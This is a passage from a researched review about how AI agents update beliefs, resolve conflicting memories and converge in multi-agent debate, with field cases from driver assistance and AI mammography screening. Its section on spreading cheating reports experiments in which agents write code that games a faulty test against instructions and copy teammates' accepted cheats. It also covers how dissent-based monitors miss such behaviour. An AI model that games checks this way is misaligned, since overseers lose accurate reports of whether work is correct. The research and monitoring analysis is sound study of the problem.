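A model can also receive an update and still answer with the old value. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were responses that hit the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when given a snapshot of the current state instead of the full history.

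In simpler tests, the researchers reassigned one variable repeatedly and asked for its latest value. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of that variable. In a related test with dialogues, a linear probe of the model's internal activity still gave the current value an average probability of 85% when the model answered with an old one. The model had taken in the update, but its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the earlier text affects the output, favoured the old values. Shifting attention toward the current value corrected most of these errors. A log showing that the model had read the nurse's note would therefore be weak evidence that it used the new weight.

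Updates can also take effect gradually. *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* (2026) checked an agent's answers during an update to its memory of a scene. After eight steps, 174 of 192 answers about changed facts still gave the old value, and after 32 steps none did. Answers about unchanged facts were 98% correct at step eight, so a test of only those facts would have missed the delay.

Several of the nine models tested in *DERELAB* correctly labelled new evidence as weakening a conclusion but didn't revise their answer. Nearly all of the models handled evidence for their current belief more accurately than evidence against it.

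The problem can compound in agents that rewrite a summary of their progress after every action. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed one agent whose summary placed it in the wrong room and said an empty pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation contradicted both claims. The agent corrected the room but repeated the claim about the pot through several more updates, even though the observations again showed that the pot was empty. This run shows that a summary can look stable because an error keeps being copied, but the researchers picked it after the fact, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

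An agent may also avoid the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets several timeouts from an online service, records that the service has failed and stops using it. The service may only have been busy, but the agent never gets a result that contradicts its record. The paper's system stores rival explanations with their probabilities, which gives the agent a reason to try the service again.

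### Conflicting memories and a hand-set risk score

If a memory holds both an old and a new value, a system can check for the conflict before it answers. *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a controller that decides whether retrieved memories should reach the model. The paper tests it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, the memory held the right answers, the wrong answers and two irrelevant records. The model's answer counted as a hallucination if it was closer in meaning to a listed wrong answer than to the right ones.

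| Model | No memory | All retrieved memories | With controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23.0% | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 16.0% | 4.3% | 4.7% |

For Gemma, retrieving conflicting memories more than doubled the hallucination rate. The controller brought the rate back down to its level without any memory, but no lower. For DeepSeek, retrieval lowered the rate, and the controller made no further difference.

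Refusals account for much of DeepSeek's improvement, because the scoring counts a refusal as safe. In a second comparison, DeepSeek refused 38% of the questions without memory and 88% with either retrieval or the controller. Among the questions it answered, the hallucination rate was about 25% without memory, 40% with retrieval and 39% with the controller, so by that measure the conflicting memories did harm its answers.

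The controller combines three signals. The first is relevance, the similarity between the question and the best-matching memory. The second, reliability, measures disagreement among the relevant memories:

reliability = average similarity × (1 − share of conflicting pairs)²

If four memories have an average similarity of 0.8 and three of their six pairs conflict, reliability is 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2. The third signal is a risk score, which the researchers set by hand according to the topic. On one dataset, a question gets 0.20, 0.50 or 0.85 depending on whether it contains certain health, legal, financial or scientific keywords. A high score makes the controller more likely to refuse.

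This risk score describes how serious an error could be, not how likely one is. Every question about apixaban would get the same score whether the patient's recorded weight was a day or a decade old. On high-risk questions, the controller cut Gemma's hallucination rate from 63% to zero by refusing to answer.

The researchers also used 3,600 recorded cases to test how well each signal predicted whether the system should use the memories. Predictions from each signal alone were right 58.1% of the time, the same as always choosing the more common action. Combining relevance and reliability did no better. Adding the hand-set risk score raised accuracy to 61.2%, and then dropping relevance raised it to 62.7%. Disagreement among memories therefore improved the controller's decisions only when combined with a topic label.

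### Holding an update until it passes a check

A system can also check a new fact before acting on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, separate recording an observation from committing it as a belief. In the apixaban case, the nurse's reading would enter the record as tentative and then go through four checks:

1. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source is highly trusted.
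2. The record must be valid at the current time.
3. If the record conflicts with a stored value, the more trusted source wins. If the sources are equally trusted, the new value waits for a person to review it. If someone else has committed a rival value since the update began, the system rejects the new one as out of date.
4. The record must not depend on anything the system is in the process of retracting.

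Until the system accepts or rejects the weight reading, it blocks actions it can't undo, such as sending the prescription. If the reading later proves wrong, the system retracts the conclusions that depended on it and flags any action it can no longer reverse.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 tasks, 60 with a trap such as a late or corrupted entry and 30 without. It beat all eight alternatives on four of five models and tied with the best on the fifth, and it was the only method that never led to a harmful action. The researchers designed the tasks around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so its lead may be smaller on other tasks. The first check is weak when the writer is a language model, because many models state confidence well above 0.6 in their wrong answers.

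Unlike MemTX, *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* takes the size of a change into account. Its filter blocks large changes that have little evidence behind them and seem to exploit a known weakness, such as flattering a user's self-image. In 400 test cases, the share in which an agent chose an attacker's tool fell from 6.5% to zero, and the filter still allowed every safe tool. The test covered the filter as a whole, so it doesn't show whether checking the size of a change helped.

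*PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses surprise more directly. The system scores each new message from 0 to 1 for how far it departs from the retrieved memories and contradicts them, then multiplies the score by a factor that is high when one memory is clearly the best match. If several memories match equally well, the factor is zero, so even a direct contradiction counts as unsurprising. When the product is below 0.2, the system strengthens existing beliefs. From 0.2 to 0.6, it stores the new information as a tentative guess, which needs repeated support to become a fact. Above 0.6, it records a new fact and weakens the old one. On LoCoMo, PreCoMem answered 73.6% of questions correctly with GPT-4o mini, compared with 71.9% for the best alternative.

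Holding a correct update for review leaves an outdated value in use. While the nurse's reading waits, the stored weight still gives a dose of 5 mg. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) instead save the new value at once and keep the old one with its source and history, so that the system can restore it. In their tests, using that history to filter out superseded statements cut the rate of stale answers from 19.4% to 10.9%.

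### Does the size of an update predict error?

None of these studies tests whether the size of an update predicts error, so treating large updates as a warning is plausible but untested here. Nous logs the surprise of every update, but Singh doesn't compare it with later mistakes. PreCoMem comes closest, because surprise determines how it handles each message, but its reported accuracy is for the whole system.

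A direct test would start with records whose true values the researchers know. They would randomly assign each record to one of five conditions:

- The true value changes, and the system receives a correct report.
- The stored value is a planted error, and the system receives a correction.
- The stored value is right, and the system receives a false report.
- The true value changes, but the system receives no report.
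- Nothing changes.

Researchers should take the sizes of the changes from real records. If they gave true and false reports the same range of sizes, they would remove the relationship between size and error that they want to test. Size may predict error well where real changes are gradual and mistakes are abrupt. For example, a recorded weight that drops from 63 kg to 36 kg in a month is more likely a typing error than real weight loss. An attacker, however, can choose a plausible false value.

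For every report, the system would record how surprising the report was and how much it changed the system's belief, before anyone checks whether the report is true. The system would answer the same questions before and after the report, and the researchers would compute a separate AUROC for each set of answers. Pooling the two sets could hide a useful signal, because a correct report of a real change means the old answer was wrong and the new one is probably right. The system should also count how often each value changes, since repeated changes may matter more than large ones. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, its software kept reclassifying her.

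Update size would also have to predict errors better than simpler measures, such as the source of the report and the age of the record. A rule that flags web pages and old weights might catch most of the same errors. Because the researchers choose how many false reports to plant, the error rates they measure won't apply to a working system. Estimating that system's error rates requires checking a random sample of its real records, including ones that haven't changed for years.

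## Experiments in which agents influence one another

Many systems let agents read one another's answers, arguments or code and then revise their own. The most studied version is multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's responses and answer again over a set number of rounds, and then vote. Designers hope the agents will correct each other's mistakes, but agents can also copy them, and agreement that comes from copying is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between answers reached independently.

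### When copying looks like agreement

Suppose agents A, B and C answer yes/no questions separately. Each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³) and wrong on 0.8% (0.2³), so a unanimous answer has a 1.5% chance of being wrong. If B and C instead copy A's answer, every vote is unanimous, but the chance of error is 20%, the same as for A alone, so a designer who still assumes independent errors underestimates the risk by a factor of 13.

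Agents may also copy the majority. If the vote is 2–1 and the dissenter gives way, the vote again becomes unanimous.

| | Unanimous votes | Error rate when unanimous | Error rate of the majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate answers | 52% | 1.5% | 10.4% |
| B and C copy A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| The dissenter joins the majority | 100% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

In the last row, the discussion changes no majority answers, so accuracy stays the same. But the designer can no longer separate the 52% of questions with a 1.5% error rate from the 48% with a 20% error rate. The AUROC of disagreement as a signal of error falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The loss is smaller in practice, because models share some errors even when they never communicate.

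### What debate does to the signal

Medical consultations between agents closely resemble the case in the last row. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model play different specialists and answer multiple-choice questions separately. A coordinator summarised their analyses, and each agent read the summary and voted again. Across three open models and two sets of questions, one from the US medical licensing exam and one in Vietnamese, agreement detected wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.69 before the consultation and 0.54 to 0.57 after it.

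On the licensing questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time when the initial votes had also been unanimous, and 58% to 63% when they had split 2–1. When the dissenter was the only agent with the right answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. The signal also weakened when the three agents were different models.

Some of this convergence might come from answering again. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, therefore compared debate with reflection, in which agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. On questions where the three agents had initially disagreed, their effective number, calculated as for panels of judges, was 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve of reflection. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage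 points over the initial vote, but made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than reflection did.

The researchers also interrupted agents after they had read the others' messages but before they had written any reasoning. Of the agents that later changed their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% under reflection. The argument that such an agent writes next is weak evidence that it checked the answer.

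Reconsidering can remove much of the disagreement between agents even when they don't see one another's answers. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether programs were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the debate, the judges had disagreed on two-thirds of the programs the panel got wrong, but after three rounds they were unanimous on every program it got wrong. Asking the judges to reconsider without seeing the other verdicts produced 80% of the rise in unanimity, and showing them those verdicts without reasons produced 92%. These figures cover fewer than half of the 600 programs, because Shu excluded those for which a judge gave no readable verdict, and the judges had disagreed more about the excluded programs.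 Far more disagreement remained after reconsideration in the experiment by Batra and colleagues, so the effect seems to depend on the models and the task.

Debate can also make stated confidence less reliable. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one model's stated confidence averaged 98% when its agents debated hard mathematics problems, but they were right only 14% of the time. For another model, stated confidence was 4.2 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones after self-correction, but only 1.4 points higher after debate.

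### Does debate correct more answers than it spoils?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that debate was less accurate on average than a majority vote on the agents' initial answers, so it offered no gain in accuracy that might justify losing the signal. The tests used five agents and seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote was right 76.9% of the time on average, while the best form of debate reached 73.8% after two rounds and fell to 70.5% after five. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vote scored 72.4% and the best debate 69.9%. Arithmetic problems account for all of Qwen's gap. Without them, the vote and the best debate were both right about 73% of the time.

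Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a simple model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and adds 1 to an answer's weight whenever it sees an agent give that answer. Say an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time, and it reads one answer from a similar agent. That answer is right with probability 0.6, which raises the reader's chance of being right to 4/6. Otherwise the chance drops to 3/6. On average it becomes

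0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is what it was before. (A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.) Individual debates can still go well or badly, but they don't improve an agent's accuracy on average.

The result depends on the assumption that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to make agents keep any right answer they gave, Qwen's average accuracy rose to 83% after five rounds. Without the key, rules that pulled agents toward the majority answer averaged 76.3% at best, slightly below the plain vote.

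Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, counted the changes in each direction. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 exam questions, and the researchers followed up 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, agents changed their answer 37% of the time. Of the 3,277 answers that survived this check, 960 changed to another agent's answer once the agents saw what the others had chosen:

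| Change | Number | Share of the answers that could change this way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong to right | 349 | 19% of wrong answers |
| Right to wrong | 295 | 20% of right answers |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 316 | 17% of wrong answers |

The agents showed some ability to recognise a right answer. After adjustment for how many agents supported each side, agents with a wrong answer switched to the right one 33% of the time when at least one other agent had it, while agents with a right answer abandoned it 24% of the time. But for about half of the wrong answers, no other agent had the right one. Letting agents read each other's full reasoning gave the same majority-vote accuracy as reconsidering alone (77.35%) and used 57% more tokens. It changed 107 majority votes from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

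Results are worse in some groups of weaker models. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested debate in ten groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups, sometimes by less than a percentage point, but raised it on school mathematics in six. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on MMLU exam questions in a group of one Llama and two Mistral models. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), changing how the prompt described the agents' relationships raised the share of initial disagreements that ended in a wrong consensus from 11.2% to 32.0%. Most of these debates used small or older models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may gain more from debate.

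### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can copy rule-breaking as well as wrong answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

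Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, where code that passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating was less common when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

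Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

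These results are a problem for a monitor that relies on dissent. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever some members of a three-agent team cheat and others don't. If each agent independently cheats 4% of the time, the team splits in 12% of cases, and if each cheats 94% of the time, it splits in 17%. Cheating is more than twenty times as common, but the monitor raises only slightly more alarms, because most teams have gone from unanimously honest to unanimously cheating. When a mostly cheating team splits, the dissenter is an honest agent whose code fails a test. In a network, cheaters cluster together, so comparing neighbours is likely to reveal less disagreement than comparing agents that are far apart.

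Dissent was more useful as a message to other agents. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. The warning had to come before the cheat was accepted. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the record already labelled the cheat as accepted. A monitor should therefore look for dissent before the system accepts any work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and put a faulty test in nearly every task, so these rates don't show how often cheating would spread in ordinary work.

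### Checking conflicts while agents work separately

*ExComm* (2026) argues for communication limited to conflicts. Four agents work on the same problem in parallel, and each keeps a list of the facts it believes. After every step, a separate module compares the lists and looks for claims that can't both be true. It checks them with tools such as a code interpreter or web search, and sends the result only to the agents involved. In the apixaban case, the module could detect that one agent lists a weight of 63 kg and another lists 58 kg, then look up when each was recorded.

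The method needs errors to show up as conflicts, and most did. With agents running Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 71.5% of errors on AIME mathematics problems contradicted another agent's belief, as did 67.0% of errors on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools. Another agent held the same false belief in 5.6% and 13.6% of cases. In the remaining cases, no other agent had a belief on the matter. (AI models classified the errors, so these shares are approximate.)

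Average accuracy across five problem sets was 46.2% with Gemini, 5.7 points above the best alternative for that model, and 62.3% with Qwen3.5-4B, 5.0 points above the best alternative. With Gemini, a form of debate adapted to these tasks scored 41.0%, barely more than the 39.8% for four agents that never communicated.

The researchers also added the parts of the system one at a time. The table shows accuracy and the share of errors that the agents later corrected.

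| Version | AIME 2024: accuracy | Errors corrected | Hardest GAIA tasks: accuracy | Errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate agents | 65.3% | 32.6% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| + conflict detection and checking | 68.3% | 33.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| + old beliefs kept beside corrections | 71.4% | 33.6% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| + agents with similar plans redirected | 72.5% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 25.6% |

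Detecting and checking conflicts raised the score on AIME 2024 by 3 points, or about one problem out of 30, and lowered the score on the GAIA tasks by 1 point. In that version, corrections overwrote the agents' beliefs. Keeping the old belief beside the correction worked better, partly because overwriting can leave several agents with the same false belief when a correction is wrong. But most of the improvement in correcting errors came only when the system also redirected agents whose plans had become too similar.

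No version redirected agents without checking conflicts, so the two may work best together. Every version that detected conflicts also checked them with tools, so the gains can't be attributed to disagreement alone. Still, *ExComm* is compatible with the debate studies. It uses disagreement that arises while agents are working mostly apart, and it settles each conflict with a tool instead of a vote.

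### Disagreement before and after contact

A system that lets agents talk should record each agent's answer before the agent sees anyone else's or reconsiders its own. Agreement among these initial answers can then be used to rank the final answers by risk. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the 80% of Qwen3-32B's final answers with the most initial agreement, 10.2% of them were wrong. Ranking the same answers by final agreement instead gave an error rate of 15.5%. Skipping the discussion whenever the initial answers were unanimous reduced the average number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7, and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

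Disagreement that remains after a discussion mainly shows whether the group has settled on an answer. Agreement isn't a safe reason to stop and act. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the accuracy of debates that stopped once the agents agreed varied from 68% to 95%. Longer discussion may not help, because *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents who agree on a wrong interpretation often keep it in later rounds. Discarding the disagreements once the agents reach a consensus is also a mistake, because *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that an ideal judge who sees only what the agents agree on can't do better than one who also sees their disagreements.

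The saved record should contain the agents' answers, since the tone of a debate can mislead. An agent told to criticize will object whether or not the answer is wrong. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave agents opinion questions and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones, but over 90% of their final choices matched their initial ones.

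Agents that share a workspace for days may have no recorded answers from before they began influencing one another. A new agent can provide an independent answer, but only if it works from the original documents rather than a memory the other agents have been updating. If the three samples in the apixaban case had discussed the dose and the dissenting sample had switched to 5 mg, the final vote would have been unanimous. Only the saved first vote would have given the doctor a reason to look for the nurse's note.

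## Evidence from systems in use

Most field evidence about disagreement comes from cars and breast cancer screening rather than language models. Errors in these settings are rare, so even an accurate signal produces many false alarms, and the people who receive the alarms may dismiss them.

### A second opinion on Tesla's Autopilot

Fridman and colleagues, who had used disagreement between image classifiers as a warning, also tested the idea on cars. The main component was the first version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers while a driver supervises. The second was a neural network that estimated the right steering angle from video of the road ahead. The data covered 420 hours of driving with Autopilot on in 16 Teslas. Autopilot disengaged 6,500 times, either because the driver took over or because the system switched itself off. The researchers counted every disengagement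 as a sign that a person could handle the situation better.

They computed disagreement in three steps:

1. Limit both steering angles to 10 degrees left or right, and divide by 10 so that each lies between −1 and 1.
2. Take the difference between the two angles in each video frame, and add up the differences over one second (30 frames).
3. Raise a warning if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees over a full second. At that setting, the false-alarm and miss rates averaged 9.6%, which the researchers describe as 90.4% accuracy in predicting whether a disengagement would follow within five seconds.

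The 90.4% figure is not the share of warnings that were right, because the researchers sampled their test windows evenly from ordinary driving and from "disengagement periods", which ran from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after it. On the road, the 6,500 disengagement periods add up to 39,000 seconds, or only about 2.6% of the 420 hours. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows what a driver could expect if the false-alarm rate and the miss rate were both 9.6%. Fridman and colleagues did not measure these results.

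| In an average hour | Seconds of driving | Seconds with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement periods | 93 | 84 |
| All other driving | 3,507 | 337 |
| Total | 3,600 | 421 |

Only about one warning in five would be correct, and the driver would get more than five minutes of false warnings an hour. The signal is still informative, because the chance of being in a disengagement period rises from 2.6% to 20% when there is a warning and falls to 0.3% when there isn't. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a device that never gave a warning would be right about 97.4% of the time.

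Even the 90.4% may be too high. Up to a sixth of the windows from disengagement periods came after the driver had taken over, when Autopilot no longer controlled the car's steering angle. Drivers also take over for ordinary reasons, such as leaving a motorway. The paper's method section doesn't support the abstract's description of the 90.4% as the share of disengagements predicted among those that human annotators had labelled as challenging.

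The second network also wasn't very independent of Autopilot. It learned to steer from periods when Autopilot was steering, so it may have learned some of its mistakes. Fridman and colleagues installed the system in a Tesla, with a screen that displayed a warning within 200 milliseconds. They report that it seemed to work during an evening rush hour, but give no counts of true and false warnings.

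Their image test assumed instead that a person would label every disputed image correctly, leaving only the errors the networks shared, on 10.7% of the images. If the person got a tenth of the disputed images wrong, the error rate would be 13.0%. Review is also less worthwhile under a looser standard that counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's top five guesses, because only 22% of the disputed images then contained an error.

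### The seconds before the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her, first from radar and then from lidar, a laser scanner.

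| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
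| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. Whenever it changed the object's class, it stopped using those positions. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object, although it had been tracking her for more than four seconds. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

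At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible and the software detected an emergency, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down toward her phone for most of the previous six seconds. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

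The repeated reclassification was a sign that the software couldn't reliably identify what it was tracking, but the system didn't treat it as a warning. It also contributed to the crash, because with each change the software discarded the earlier positions that showed the pedestrian was moving across the road. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to allow for people crossing mid-block, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much discarding the earlier positions contributed to the crash.

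One fatal Uber crash cannot show that unstable classifications predict crashes. As with other changes to stored beliefs, testing this signal requires knowing how often it appears when no error follows. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If similar instability had occurred on just 1% of those trips, an alarm based on it would have sounded on about 500 of them, but only one such death occurred. The investigators examined these few seconds because someone had died, and there is no matching table for the uneventful trips.

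The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which might have disagreed with Uber's system. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

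### Mammograms that readers disagree about

Breast screening provides much better data, because thousands of women go through the same procedure and biopsies settle many disputed cases. In Sweden, two radiologists usually read each mammogram separately. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, added an AI system as a third reader at a Stockholm hospital. Their trial, ScreenTrustCAD, included 55,581 women. The radiologists made their first reading without seeing the AI's result or each other's, and a flag from any of the three readers sent the case to a consensus discussion. The readers flagged 6,002 women, the discussions led to 1,716 recalls, and 269 of the women had cancer.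 The radiologists had flagged 250 of them, and the other 19 were among the 1,898 women whom only the AI had flagged.

The trial also estimated what would happen if the AI replaced one of the radiologists. One radiologist and the AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but after discussion, 4% fewer women were recalled and 261 cancers were found instead of 250.

A later analysis of the trial shows that a flag's meaning depended on who raised it. The first two columns of figures come from the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is their product.

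| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

When one radiologist had flagged a mammogram, cancer was far more likely if the AI also flagged it than if a second radiologist did. One would expect this if radiologists tend to be misled by the same harmless features and the AI by different ones. The result is good evidence for comparing different kinds of components, at least when both are accurate.

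The consensus discussions recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Either the radiologists were good at rejecting the AI's false alarms, or they also rejected some real cancers. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two readers had seen nothing made the radiologists less likely to recall a woman. The trial couldn't show whether they rejected real cancers, because women who weren't recalled had no further tests. The 49,579 women whom no reader flagged had no further tests either, so the trial doesn't show how often all three readers missed a cancer.

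### Alerts in routine screening

In Germany, disagreement between radiologists and an AI system triggered alerts during breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist using the AI. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert showed the radiologist where to look again. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had recorded a judgement, so it couldn't influence the first reading.

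Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077, of whom 204 had cancer. So at least 9.1% of the women with alerts had cancer, compared with 0.6% of all women in the AI group. Cancer was much rarer when the disagreement went the other way. Of the 8,032 women whose cases went to a consensus conference although the AI had labelled them normal, 20 (0.25%) had cancer. The AI's thresholds explain part of this difference, since it labelled only 1.5% of the mammograms highly suspicious but 59% normal.

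The radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The alerts can't explain the whole difference. A second radiologist would have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway, and the AI also marked the mammograms it considered normal. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so women weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, although the researchers adjusted for differences in readers and in the AI's predictions.

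Using AI as an extra reader creates more work than using it as an alert. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI alongside two radiologists for 15,356 women in Germany. Cases sent to consensus rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and cancers found rose from 105 to 115. The share of consensus cases with cancer fell from 7.5% to 5.1%, and was 1.2% among the 861 extra cases.

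Nine of those ten extra cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a slow-growing, lower-risk type. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A count of errors caught would not show this difference. The paper reports a combined sensitivity of 100% for the three readers, but it includes only cancers that at least one of them flagged, which guarantees that figure.

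AI can improve screening without comparing readers' judgments. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists could also see its findings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group later had an interval cancer, one that appears between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the control group. These results showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure, but the trial did not test disagreement as a signal.

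### When people overrule the signal

Long follow-up can show whether the cases that people dismissed were harmless. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up records. They replaced the second human reader's original decision with that of an AI system from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration (the British term for a consensus decision). Because the cases were old, these decisions affected no patients.

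Of the 45,602 women in the analysis, 723 had a cancer found through screening or symptoms, at the time or during follow-up. The table shows how many of those cancers each pair of readers would have detected.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one reader flagged the cancer | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |

The first row gives a rare measurement of false agreement. Two human readers both judged the mammogram clear for 44% of the cancers, compared with 35% for a human and the AI. These figures are upper limits on how often both readers were wrong, since some of the tumours may not have been visible, or even present, at the time of the mammogram. The AI also flagged more healthy women, so its advantage isn't entirely due to making different mistakes from the human readers.

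Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, including 80 whose cancers were originally found only after the screening. They often had reason to doubt the AI, since it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose tumour location was on record. But in 24 of the 84, it had marked the tumour and nothing else. A system that records only the final decision would count all 93 cases as false alarms.

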